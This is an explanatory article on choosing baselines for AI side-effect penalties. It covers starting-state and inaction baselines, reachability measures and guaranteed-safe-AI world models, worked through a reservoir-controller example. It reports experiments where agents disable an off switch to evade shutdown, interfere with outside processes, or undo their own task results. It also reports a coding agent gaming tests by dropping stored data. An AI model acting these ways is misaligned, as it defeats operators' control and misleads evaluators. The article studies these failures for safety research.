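# Choosing the no-action baseline for impact penalties when the world model is incomplete

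## Deviation penalties, baselines and partial world models

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system causes but that its task does not require. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room might break a vase, or a program hunting a computer virus might delete unrelated files. A deviation penalty is a general way to discourage side effects. It reduces the system's reward according to how far the world is from a baseline, a state or trajectory that the designer chooses for comparison. The baseline is roughly how things would be if the system had not intervened. The penalty therefore gives the system a reason to spare the vase and the files, even though nobody wrote a rule about either.

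Researchers developed deviation penalties for reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by collecting numerical reward, and ran their best-known experiments in tiny simulated worlds that a computer could represent in full. Guaranteed safe AI is a more recent family of proposals for checking a system's behaviour mathematically inside a formal model of the world. Such a model leaves out most of what exists. A deviation penalty that relies on it compares one simplified world with another, or a simplified world with the real one, and either comparison can be inaccurate.

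### Why penalise change in general

An autonomous vehicle that minimises travel time will drive through a puddle at speed and soak people on the pavement, which is optimal under its designers' model because the model has no penalty for wet pedestrians. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, use this case to argue that side effects come from incomplete knowledge, because the system affects aspects of the environment that its model and objective leave out. Some of these gaps are discovered very late. A robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on her floor in South Korea, a problem that emerged only after the product had reached Asia. They argue that designers cannot anticipate every such effect and include it in the model beforehand.

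Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the same difficulty to the reward, which they split into a part for the task and a part for how the system should treat its environment whatever the task. Designers usually get the first part roughly right because they were thinking about the task, but the second has to cover everything else that could happen. A penalty on large changes is a coarse substitute for the second part. The argument for it is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary large change is more likely to make things worse than better.

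### The penalised reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at time step $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ the system's action and $r$ the ordinary task reward. The action leads to the state $s_{t+1}$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the same moment. The deviation measure $d$ quantifies the difference between these two states, and the weight $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of deviation.

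Two examples from the same work show what the weight $\beta$ has to do. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and walking around it takes slightly longer. In the other, the task is to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose that the shortcut through the vase is worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 1. Any $\beta$ between 1 and 50 then makes the agent avoid the vase and make the omelette, as the designer wants. But the formula doesn't represent which change the task required. It only weighs the penalty against the reward at stake, so if the designer makes the shortcut worth 60 points, the agent breaks the vase too.

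Penalties of this form also appear outside the literature on side effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the utility of an action as its outcome minus $\beta$ times a harm rate. The harm rate compares the action with a reference action that the designer fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy.

The formula is useful for analysis because a designer can choose $s'$ and $d$ separately. There are three standard candidates for the baseline: the state of the world when the system was switched on (the starting-state baseline), the state it would be in now if the system had never acted (the inaction baseline), and the state it would be in now if the system had skipped only its latest action (the stepwise-inaction baseline). The last two need a null action, often called noop, to represent doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues stipulate that it has the same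 effect as turning the system off for one step. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the side-effects literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not for scoring how well a system performs.

### Measuring the deviation

The simplest way to measure deviation is to list some features of the world and take the difference in each. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review one such proposal, which would track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of a stock exchange, and define impact as the largest expected difference. When only one quantity matters, the measure is the absolute difference, $|x - x'|$.

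Other measures use reachability to assess what the system could still do from the present state. Let $N$ be the number of steps that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$, and let $\gamma_r$ be a discount factor of at most 1. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is the highest expected value of $\gamma_r^N$ that any policy achieves, $R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\gamma_r^N]$. It is 1 if the world is already in $y$ and 0 if no policy ever gets there.

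*Unreachability* measures how hard it has become to get from the current state to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

*Relative reachability* is the average loss, over all the possible states $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the world, in how easily the system can reach them from the current state rather than from the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(R(s'_t; z_i) - R(s_t; z_i),\, 0\big)$$

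*Attainable utility* is the average change in how well the system could do at each of a set $\mathcal{R}$ of other goals, where $V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward that it could collect for goal $r$ starting from $s$:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

Unreachability is at its maximum of 1 once the baseline state is out of reach, so a system that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways. The system can later push it back, but ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route allows a return to the exact starting arrangement, so unreachability gives both the full penalty,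 and the system took the short route with all three baselines. Relative reachability and attainable utility led to the longer route with all three, because a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach.

Relative reachability and attainable utility both use the difference $x$ between the baseline's value and the current state's value, with losses counted as positive. In the formulas above, relative reachability uses a *truncated* difference, $\max(x, 0)$, which counts only losses, while attainable utility uses an *absolute* difference, $|x|$, which counts gains as well. This choice has large consequences, and either measure works with either function.

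Penalising gains as well as losses can stop a system from evading shutdown. In one experiment, the system could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch under the truncated versions of both measures but not under the absolute versions. Escaping shutdown leaves the system able to do more than it could in the baseline, and the truncated versions count only losses, so they register no deviation. However, the absolute versions also penalise welcome changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. A penalty on all change would discourage the controller from doing so.

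Their plant also shows how a poor deviation measure can undermine an impact penalty. Some waste products are toxic, while others, such as oxygen, are harmless. If the measure is the mass of waste the plant releases compared with an idle plant, the system has a reason to choose whichever reaction produces the least waste for its output, even though that waste may be mostly toxic. Changing $\beta$ does not help, because the measure counts toxic and harmless waste equally.

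### A price or a limit

The designer can also impose the deviation penalty as a hard limit, $d \leq B$, where $B$ is a deviation budget, and let the system maximise its task reward among the plans that satisfy it.

Under the first form, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of deviation. With $\beta = 2$, a plan with a deviation of 10 incurs a penalty of 20 points. The system carries out the plan if it earns 25 and drops it if it earns 15. A budget of 8 forbids the plan in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues preferred the penalty because a limit can be too rigid. For example, a rule that the system must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid making the omelette at any reward. That objection is strongest when the limit allows no deviation at all. A budget above zero can allow for broken eggs, but someone has to know how many to allow. It also leaves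 all deviation below the budget unpenalized, whereas the first form penalizes any deviation.

Lindner and colleagues note that the penalty weight can act as the Lagrange multiplier of a constrained problem, so for a given limit there is a weight at which the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution. That weight is hard to find. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average result on a performance function that encoded the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the system. Outside a test world, nobody has such a function, and a designer who had one could use it as the reward and would not need a penalty. Naiff and Goel consider the natural alternative of starting with a weight so high that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system completes the task. This procedure assumes that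 there is a range of weights at which the system is both useful and safe. If that range is narrow, a single reduction can skip it, and the system goes from doing nothing to causing harm.

A limit on impact suits verification better than a penalty does. A plan either stays within the limit or doesn't, and someone can try to prove that it does. The limit is also expressed in the units of whatever is being measured, so an engineer or a regulator can argue about it without knowing anything about the reward.

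### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and described its three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, at best a proof that anyone can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

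Their formal version fixes what each part takes in and gives back. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The set represents uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. A model that returns a single distribution is a special case. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and a verifier computes or estimates that number. The system passes if the number falls in a permissible range. The real world is not an input to any of these functions, and it affects the result only through the quality of $m$.

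Two of the requirements that Dalrymple and colleagues set for the world model are in slight tension. The model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should overestimate them where feasible. But it need not be complete. The right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use, and the model may make imprecise predictions about some properties of the world and none about others. The two requirements fit together well when the specification is narrow. For example, one of the near-term applications they list is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a model for that purpose does not need to include the weather.

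Work on such systems is under way, though building the models remains the main difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but notes that models based on sound abstractions of physical laws are still challenging to construct. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann uses inaction as the baseline in an example specification, which caps how likely the system may make a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

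### A catch-all inside an incomplete model

A specification that lists forbidden outcomes protects only against the outcomes on the list. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent delivered six times the throughput, but its version no longer stored the values it was given. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could compute each one again when asked, and it failed none of the correctness tests. Nobody had written down that the store must keep the data its clients send. Krentsel and colleagues call this a requirement gap, the difference between what people want and what they stated. The predictable test data were a model gap, the difference between the real world and the evaluator's model of it. A formal proof that the software meets its requirements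 under the model does not close either gap.

A general deviation limit is meant to narrow the requirement gap. The designer cannot list every harm, but most sizable harms involve a large change in something, so a cap on every kind of change should cover many harms that the list missed. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this approach when they discuss "conservative" safety predicates, which are meant to be sufficient for safety without being necessary for it. A limit also meets their condition that a specification can be fully satisfied, so that the pressure to optimise can stop.

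The limit can only constrain effects that the model represents. The model must cover every effect relevant to the specification, and if the specification is "do not change much of anything", every effect is relevant. The model would then have to be complete, and no model is. The designer can instead apply the limit only to the variables that the model represents. The proof then holds, but the limit catches changes only in things that somebody already thought to include, which were the most likely to be on the list of named harms anyway. The model gap therefore undermines a clause that was meant to address the requirement gap.

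Naiff and Goel came close to this point in their work on reinforcement learning. They divided the problem of low impact into three parts (the baseline, the measure and the world model) and observed that a system will use the same imperfect model to compute both the baseline and the deviation from it. They thought the world model was as important as the other two parts, but knew of little literature on it. The early experiments could not have exposed the problem because Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to work out what the null action would have led to.

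Still, abstraction makes verification tractable, and as Krentsel and colleagues stress, an omission does damage only when the missing piece decides the outcome. A variable inside the model can also stand in for one outside it. Naiff and Goel give the moon as an example. People might not care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would disrupt so much else that an impact measure should count it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the broader complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This reply is fair for an assumption that appears in the model as a number, such as a rate of inflow, but much weaker for an omitted variable, because the model contains nothing about it for an auditor to question.

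Even a formal proof cannot show that a world model matches its environment. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a system learns the rules of small puzzle environments by acting in them, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms what follows from those rules. Only further interaction can test whether the learned rules fit the environment.

### A reservoir controller

These errors can be measured in a small example where an AI system controls the outflow of a reservoir. The water level starts at 100 cm, and rain and snowmelt together add 3 cm a day. The formal world model has no variable for snow, so it includes only 2 cm a day of inflow. The system releases 1 cm of water a day for 10 days. The null action is to release nothing, and the deviation measure is the absolute difference between two water levels. The model also omits a wetland downstream.

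| Quantity | In the world | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 100 cm | 100 cm |
| Inflow per day | 3 cm | 2 cm |
| Release per day, controller running | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| Release per day, null action | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| State of the wetland | changes with the water it receives | no variable |

With the controller running, the real level after 10 days is $100 + 10 \times (3 - 1) = 120$ cm. If the controller had never acted, the level would have been $100 + 10 \times 3 = 130$ cm. The true impact on the level is therefore $|120 - 130| = 10$ cm. The water that accounts for this difference has gone downstream to the wetland, and the model does not represent any effects it had there.

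## The starting-state baseline

The starting-state baseline stays the same however long the system runs:

$$s'_t = s_0 \quad \text{for all } t$$

For the reservoir, this means a water level of 100 cm on day 1, on day 10 and in ten years' time.

### Origins in safe exploration

The idea comes from research on safe exploration, which studies how a machine can learn by trial and error without wrecking itself. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) consider a robot helicopter learning to fly. Most exploration methods of the time assumed that the learner could eventually recover from any mistake, but a helicopter can't recover from a crash. They define a policy as $\delta$-safe if the machine can return to its home state $s_0$ with probability at least $\delta$ when someone recalls it. This is close to a hard limit on unreachability. With a discount factor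 $\gamma_r$ of 1, $R(s_t; s_0)$ is the highest probability of ever getting back to the start, so requiring it to be at least $\delta$ gives a deviation budget of $1 - \delta$.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains an agent to return to its starting state. One policy attempts the task, while a second, the reset policy, earns reward for reaching states that are likely at the start of an attempt. Before each action, the method estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. If the estimate is below a threshold, the method blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task.

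In both lines of work, the starting state is a good one to return to, such as a helicopter on the ground or a robot standing upright. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this can also be true for side effects. If doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the designer may prefer to compare the world with a past state that people considered desirable, and the starting state is an obvious candidate.

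### One state to record

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents test environments for side effects, notes that a starting-state baseline requires no computation, whereas the inaction baseline at time $t$ requires advancing a copy of $s_0$ by $t$ steps.

Another advantage for guaranteed safe AI is that engineers can measure the starting state, for example by reading the water level off a gauge. A simulated no-action trajectory can be wrong, and once the system has acted, nobody can check it directly by observing what would have happened otherwise. The world model needs variables that describe the starting state and a way to measure them. When a verifier checks a plan before it runs, the model still has to simulate the plan's effects, but not a second trajectory in which the system does nothing.

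The starting-state baseline reduces only the computation needed for the baseline, and the deviation measure can still require a lot. Computing relative reachability exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can decide this efficiently for every large problem.

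### Interference

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) identified the flaw early. An agent penalized for the distance between the present state and an initial state would avoid causing change itself, but it would also try to stop change from all other sources, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. This is interference, in which an agent lowers its penalty by stopping changes it did not cause.

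To test for interference, Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world that represents a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and moving carries no penalty. The agent can reach the goal by going left and then down, which leaves the sushi alone, or by stepping into the sushi's square, which knocks the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

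They used the same design for their main comparisons in all their grid worlds. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each state and updates it with experience. Training lasted 10,000 episodes. The rate of random exploration fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000 and stayed at 0 for the rest. They picked each penalty's weight from the eight candidates by its performance over the last 100 episodes, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They then rescaled the scores so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the undesired behaviour scored 0.

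An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, meaning it left the sushi alone most of the time. Adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with the starting-state baseline made the agent's behaviour worse: it took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. With either of the other baselines, agents with these penalties scored close to 1.

Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Those states were reachable at the start, so relative reachability counts each of them as a loss, even though the agent did not cause this. If the agent knocks the dish off the belt, many of those states stay reachable. Attainable utility also changes when the sushi is eaten, because goals that involve it become impossible. Tuning the penalty weight could not help, because interfering took no extra steps and so even a small penalty decided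 between the two routes.

Plain unreachability did not lead to interference in this experiment. The agent could not return to the exact starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1, its maximum. A constant penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer one route over another of the same length, and the agent behaved much as it did with no penalty.

This was a feature of the sushi world, and unreachability does not avoid interference in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, analyse a world with only two states. Under the default course of action, the world moves irreversibly from the first state to the second, but the agent can also choose an action that keeps it in the first. They reward the agent for being able to reach possible future goals, where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that the goal is the first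 or the second state. The agent has an incentive to interfere whenever

$$F(0) > (1 - \gamma) F(1)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A reward for reversibility is the special case where the starting state is the only goal. Then $F(0) = 1$ and $F(1) = 0$, so the condition always holds. Unreachability therefore leads to interference when the agent can preserve the starting state.

The same work includes a version of the sushi world where interfering takes longer than going straight to the goal. An agent rewarded for keeping all possible future goals within reach still took the sushi off the belt in every episode, but it left the sushi alone when a comparison with a do-nothing policy was added. The first reward closely resembles relative reachability with a starting-state baseline, because the reachability of each state from $s_0$ is fixed and the agent can only affect how much it can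 still reach now. The result suggests that an agent will accept some delay to interfere, although the experimenters had set the weight as high as the task allowed.

A separate experiment rules out poor learning as the cause. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compared seven agents in five grid worlds. In one world, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should leave the pallet alone. Only the agent that measured attainable utility from the starting state blocked it, even though this agent had a perfect model and planned optimally nine steps ahead. In other worlds it behaved well: it kept a crate out of a corner and avoided colliding with a pacing person.

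Later research has largely dropped this baseline. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues found that recent work mainly used the inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility, also measures impact from a baseline action rather than from the starting state.

### What the reservoir controller gains by interfering

In the reservoir, rain and snowmelt play the part of the conveyor belt. Let $n$ be the natural inflow per day and $u$ the release per day, both in centimetres. After $t$ days the level is $100 + (n - u)t$, so the deviation from the starting state is

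$$d = |n - u| \, t$$

The true impact is $u\,t$, the difference from a reservoir that the controller never touched. With the real inflow of 3 cm a day, the results on day 10 are as follows.

| Release per day | Level on day 10 | Deviation from starting state | True impact on level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (idle) | 130 cm | 30 cm | 0 cm |
| 1 cm (the real controller) | 120 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 cm | 110 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
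| 3 cm | 100 cm | 0 cm | 30 cm |

The deviation ranks the controllers in exactly the reverse order of their true impact. The idle controller has the largest deviation, while the one that releases all the inflow has none, even though it has sent three times as much water into the wetland as the real controller. In every row the deviation and the true impact add up to 30 cm, so each extra centimetre of impact lowers the measured deviation by a centimetre.

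The penalty formula subtracts $\beta d$ at every step, so the penalties add up. Over ten days, the idle controller loses $(3 + 6 + \dots + 30)\beta = 165\beta$ points, the real controller loses $110\beta$, and a controller that holds the level at 100 cm loses nothing. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) formally define an interference incentive as a case where some policy does better than the default policy when the task reward is zero. The penalty meets this definition because holding the level at 100 cm does better than the default, idling, by $165\beta$.

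A hard limit has the same problem. If the limit on deviation is 15 cm, the real controller exceeds it on day 8, when the deviation reaches 16 cm. An idle controller exceeds it on day 6, at 18 cm. Switching the system off, which is normally the safe response to a fault, would therefore violate the specification two days sooner than leaving it running.

### Drift from omitted variables

Suppose the controller uses the formal model, which omits snow, to plan a constant release of 2 cm a day that will keep the level at 100 cm. In the model, the deviation stays at zero. On day 10, the gauge reads 110 cm. The extra 10 cm is snowmelt, which the controller did not cause and the model could not represent, but it all counts as deviation. If the snow keeps melting at the same rate, the deviation reaches 20 cm on day 20 and 30 cm on day 30. Any omitted variable that changes a measured one has this effect.

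Adding snow to the model doesn't solve the problem, because a better model only helps the controller interfere more precisely. The controller would forecast the full inflow and release all of it, so its measured deviation would fall from 10 cm to zero while its true impact rose from 20 cm to 30 cm. An idle controller's measured deviation would remain 30 cm under either model, because the baseline doesn't depend on the forecast. This independence protects the baseline from errors in the simulated no-action trajectory, but it also prevents the baseline from benefiting when the simulation is right.

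The designer could try to choose variables that don't drift. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the state is represented. If the state includes the angle of the blades, it changes constantly, but it stays the same if it includes only whether the fan is on. This works for a fan, whose motion is regular and well understood. For the reservoir, the designer would have to replace the water level with the level minus the natural inflow so far. That requires forecasting or measuring the inflow, and the result amounts to the inaction baseline.

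### When the starting state is good enough

The best defence of this baseline is that some tasks are closed, static or very short, so the world has little chance to drift. The exact condition is that the null action leaves the starting state unchanged. If $I(s)$ is the state that follows from $s$ after one null action, the condition is

$$I(s_0) = s_0$$

If $I$ leaves $s_0$ unchanged, applying it any number of times still gives $s_0$, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are identical. This was true in the box-pushing world of the 2018 experiments, where nothing moved unless the agent moved it. It can also be true for a robot arm in a sealed work cell.

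Closing the system to outside influence does not by itself make the deviation equal the controller's true impact. Suppose engineers divert all the water that flows into the reservoir. If nothing else changes the level, then $n = 0$, and a controller that releases 1 cm a day has a deviation of 10 cm on day 10, which is its true impact. But if 0.5 cm a day evaporates, its deviation is 15 cm, and an idle controller has a deviation of 5 cm.

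A short task reduces the error but doesn't correct the ranking. After one day with the original inflow, the deviation is 3 cm for the idle controller, 2 cm for the real one and 0 for the one that holds the level constant. The true impacts are 0, 1 and 3 cm respectively. A hard limit of 15 cm would allow errors of this size for a few days. A penalty would still favour interference from the first day, and in the sushi world a small incentive was enough because interfering had no downside for the agent. Short tasks also offer little protection against sudden irreversible events, since the person can eat the sushi in a moment.

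People also sometimes want a controller to resist drift. If a level above 125 cm would flood a village, holding the water at 100 cm is useful. If the operators are counting on the spring melt to fill the reservoir for the summer, holding it at 100 cm wastes their water. The starting-state baseline gives the same deviation in both cases. Turner and colleagues write that choosing this baseline assumes the initial state is already arranged to suit the true objective. That assumption is doubtful for a reservoir in early spring, though it may hold for a tidy room.

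A partial world model can also make a changing environment look static. If the reservoir model left out rain as well as snow, the modeled water level would stay at 100 cm under the null action, and a verifier could prove that $I(s_0) = s_0$ in the model. But the real reservoir would rise to 103 cm if the controller were left idle for a day.

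## The inaction baseline

Unlike the starting state, the inaction baseline (the world as it would be now if the system had never acted) moves along with rain, conveyor belts and everything else that the system does not control. Krakovna and colleagues write it as

$$s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$$

The superscript is the step from which the system takes only null actions, here step 0. $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ after one null action, so $s_1^{(0)} = I(s_0)$, $s_2^{(0)} = I(I(s_0))$, and so on. Naiff and Goel point out that if the environment is stochastic, the baseline is a random variable rather than a single state.

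### Why interference disappears

Changes that the system did not cause also happen in the no-action trajectory, so they cancel out. In the sushi world, the person eats the sushi in the baseline too, and the agent gains nothing by knocking the dish off the belt. In the reservoir, the deviation on day $t$ is

$$d = |(100 + (n - u)t) - (100 + nt)| = ut$$

The natural inflow $n$ cancels, so the deviation depends only on the release $u$. On day 10 the deviation is 10 cm, which is the controller's true impact. The controller that holds the level at 100 cm had no deviation from the starting state, but it deviates from the inaction baseline by 30 cm.

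Idling causes no deviation from the baseline, so no policy can have a lower penalty. Over ten days, the idle controller loses nothing, the real one loses $(1 + 2 + \dots + 10)\beta = 55\beta$ points, and the one that holds the level constant loses $165\beta$. A hard limit also becomes compatible with shutdown. If the limit is 15 cm and the operators switch the real controller off on day 10, the deviation stays at 10 cm.

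Comparing the real level with a simulated baseline gives these figures only if the simulation uses the real inflow of 3 cm a day rather than the formal model's 2 cm.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a comparison of this kind for AI systems that might be far more capable than people. Their penalised reward is $U = u - \mu R$, the task score minus the weighted impact. They put an upper bound on $u$ that the system can easily approach, so that no gain on the task can outweigh an enormous impact.

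$R$ compares the worlds in which the AI turns on, an event they label $X$, with the worlds in which it never does, $\neg X$. The second event needs a probability above zero, so they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would also seal the AI in a box, where nobody can see whether it is running. The worlds then differ because of what the AI decides, and not because people know that it exists. (The noop version that Krakovna and colleagues use is slightly different, since there the system is present but does nothing.)

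Compared atom by atom, the two sets of worlds always differ. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world $w$ by a very long list $V_w$ of coarse and varied features, the proposal that Naiff and Goel later reviewed. They call this method "twenty billion questions". One version of the impact is

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

$R$ is the largest change that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of feature values. If one combination has a probability of 0.30 with the AI on and 0.28 with it off, and no other combination's probability changes by more, then $R = 0.02$.

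The method's safety comes from having a long and varied list of features. An AI that seized a large share of the world's resources would disturb some of them. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of features, so it is hard to find a harmful plan that changes none of them. Armstrong and Levinstein think that constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions of features, if not billions. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every feature to any value, so the penalty has to stop it earlier.

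Nobody has to measure these features precisely, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself and $R$ is its own best estimate. The estimates must include the large, foreseeable consequences of the AI's plans, because a consequence that the AI fails to foresee adds nothing to $R$. But they can be poor where the world is chaotic. Armstrong and Levinstein even consider the AI's limitations helpful, because a feature that it cannot predict will have similar probabilities in both cases.

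In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and that vote decides the election. They would call the AI's impact low, since many minor effects could have swung an election that close. *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of scenarios for checking such proposals, expresses some doubt about this, because a system that can tip many close calls may have too much influence over the world.

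Lindner and colleagues note that a system that predicts well, for example with a powerful physics engine, will find more differences between the outcomes of acting and not acting. In a chaotic environment, every action then carries a heavy penalty and the system does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the system acts, the penalty may no longer deter real side effects. Measuring impact with coarse features helps only partly, because small disturbances can grow until they change even coarse features such as the weather.

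A small formal model removes most of the protection that the long list provided. The reservoir model has one feature, the water level, so the controller only has to keep that level close to its baseline. Because the model is also deterministic, if engineers sort the level into bins, $R$ is 0 when the two simulated levels fall in the same bin and 1 when they fall in different bins, whether they are 10 cm or 10 m apart. Using the absolute difference in levels avoids this second problem but still covers only one feature.

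The tolerance for poor prediction also becomes dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind chaos and fundamental limits on information, which no forecaster could overcome. But a hydrologist could estimate what an extra 10 cm of reservoir water would do to the wetland. Because the model has no variable for the wetland, that effect adds exactly zero to the measured impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI able to modify itself might alter the module that produces its probability estimates, and so change the penalty. A fixed formal model is safer in this respect, because a controller cannot alter the model if the designer fixes it in advance and somebody else runs it.

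### Offsetting

People usually give a system a task because they want the world to be different from how it would otherwise be. Under the inaction baseline, that difference counts as deviation for as long as it lasts, so the system has a reason to reverse it, a behavior called offsetting.

Krakovna and colleagues tested whether agents undo their own work under the inaction baseline. In their grid world, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it falls off the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to remove the vase and then leave it alone. An agent with no impact penalty did so almost every time, scoring 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the inaction baseline, many agents took the vase off the belt, collected the 50 points and then put it back to be broken, scoring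 0.

| Deviation measure | Discounted ($\gamma_r = 0.99$) | Undiscounted ($\gamma_r = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | offset | did not offset |
| Relative reachability, truncated | offset | did not offset |
| Relative reachability, absolute | offset | offset |
| Attainable utility, truncated | sometimes offset | not run |
| Attainable utility, absolute | offset | not run |

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for truncated attainable utility to learning that had probably not converged. They left out the undiscounted version because of similar convergence problems.

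Undiscounted, truncated relative reachability avoided offsetting because it gave no penalty for removing the vase from the belt. Without a discount, reachability depends only on whether the agent can ever get to a state, however long it takes. An agent that has taken the vase off the belt can still put it back, so it can reach every state it could have reached from the baseline. Once the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent with an intact vase can reach more states than it could from the baseline, but truncation excludes gains in reachability, so the deviation stays at zero.

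With discounting, a state counts as less reachable the more steps the agent needs to get there. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent needs more steps to reach the states in which it is broken, so there is a small loss of reachability at every step. The absolute difference also penalizes the gain in reachability from having an intact vase. The agent loses no reward by putting the vase back, so even a very small penalty is enough to make it do so.

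Ignoring reversible changes avoids offsetting but has a serious drawback. In a model that contains only the water level, a controller could raise and lower the reservoir by metres without penalty, as long as it could always bring the level back.

The off-switch experiment makes truncation look worse. With this baseline, undiscounted truncated relative reachability had left the vase alone, but it was among the truncated measures that disabled the switch. The absolute versions did not disable the switch, but they were the ones that reliably put the vase back. Undiscounted unreachability passed both tests, but it had pushed the box into the corner. No measure in these experiments behaved well in all four worlds with this baseline. However, the off-switch result depends on how the environment represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that the pattern did not hold in a different environment,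 where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

The reservoir controller can offset too. Suppose its task is to send 10 cm of water downstream by day 10, and the dam has a pump that can return water to the reservoir. The controller earns its reward on day 10. If it then does nothing, the level stays 10 cm below the baseline and the controller loses $10\beta$ points a day, or $100\beta$ by day 20. If it pumps the 10 cm back on day 11, it loses nothing more. The measured deviation is then zero, even though the wetland, which the model omits, has had a flood followed by a drought.

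### When offsetting is wanted

Lindner and colleagues explain why offsetting happens by looking at what designers reward. Their argument has these steps:

1. The designer rewards a state that signals that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt.
2. The reason for the task is often one of its consequences, such as the vase staying whole.
3. In all but simple tasks, the designer cannot assign a reward to every consequence, so most of them have a reward of zero.
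4. The consequences would not have occurred without the system, so the penalty treats them as deviation.
5. After collecting its reward, the system can therefore lower its penalty by undoing the consequences.

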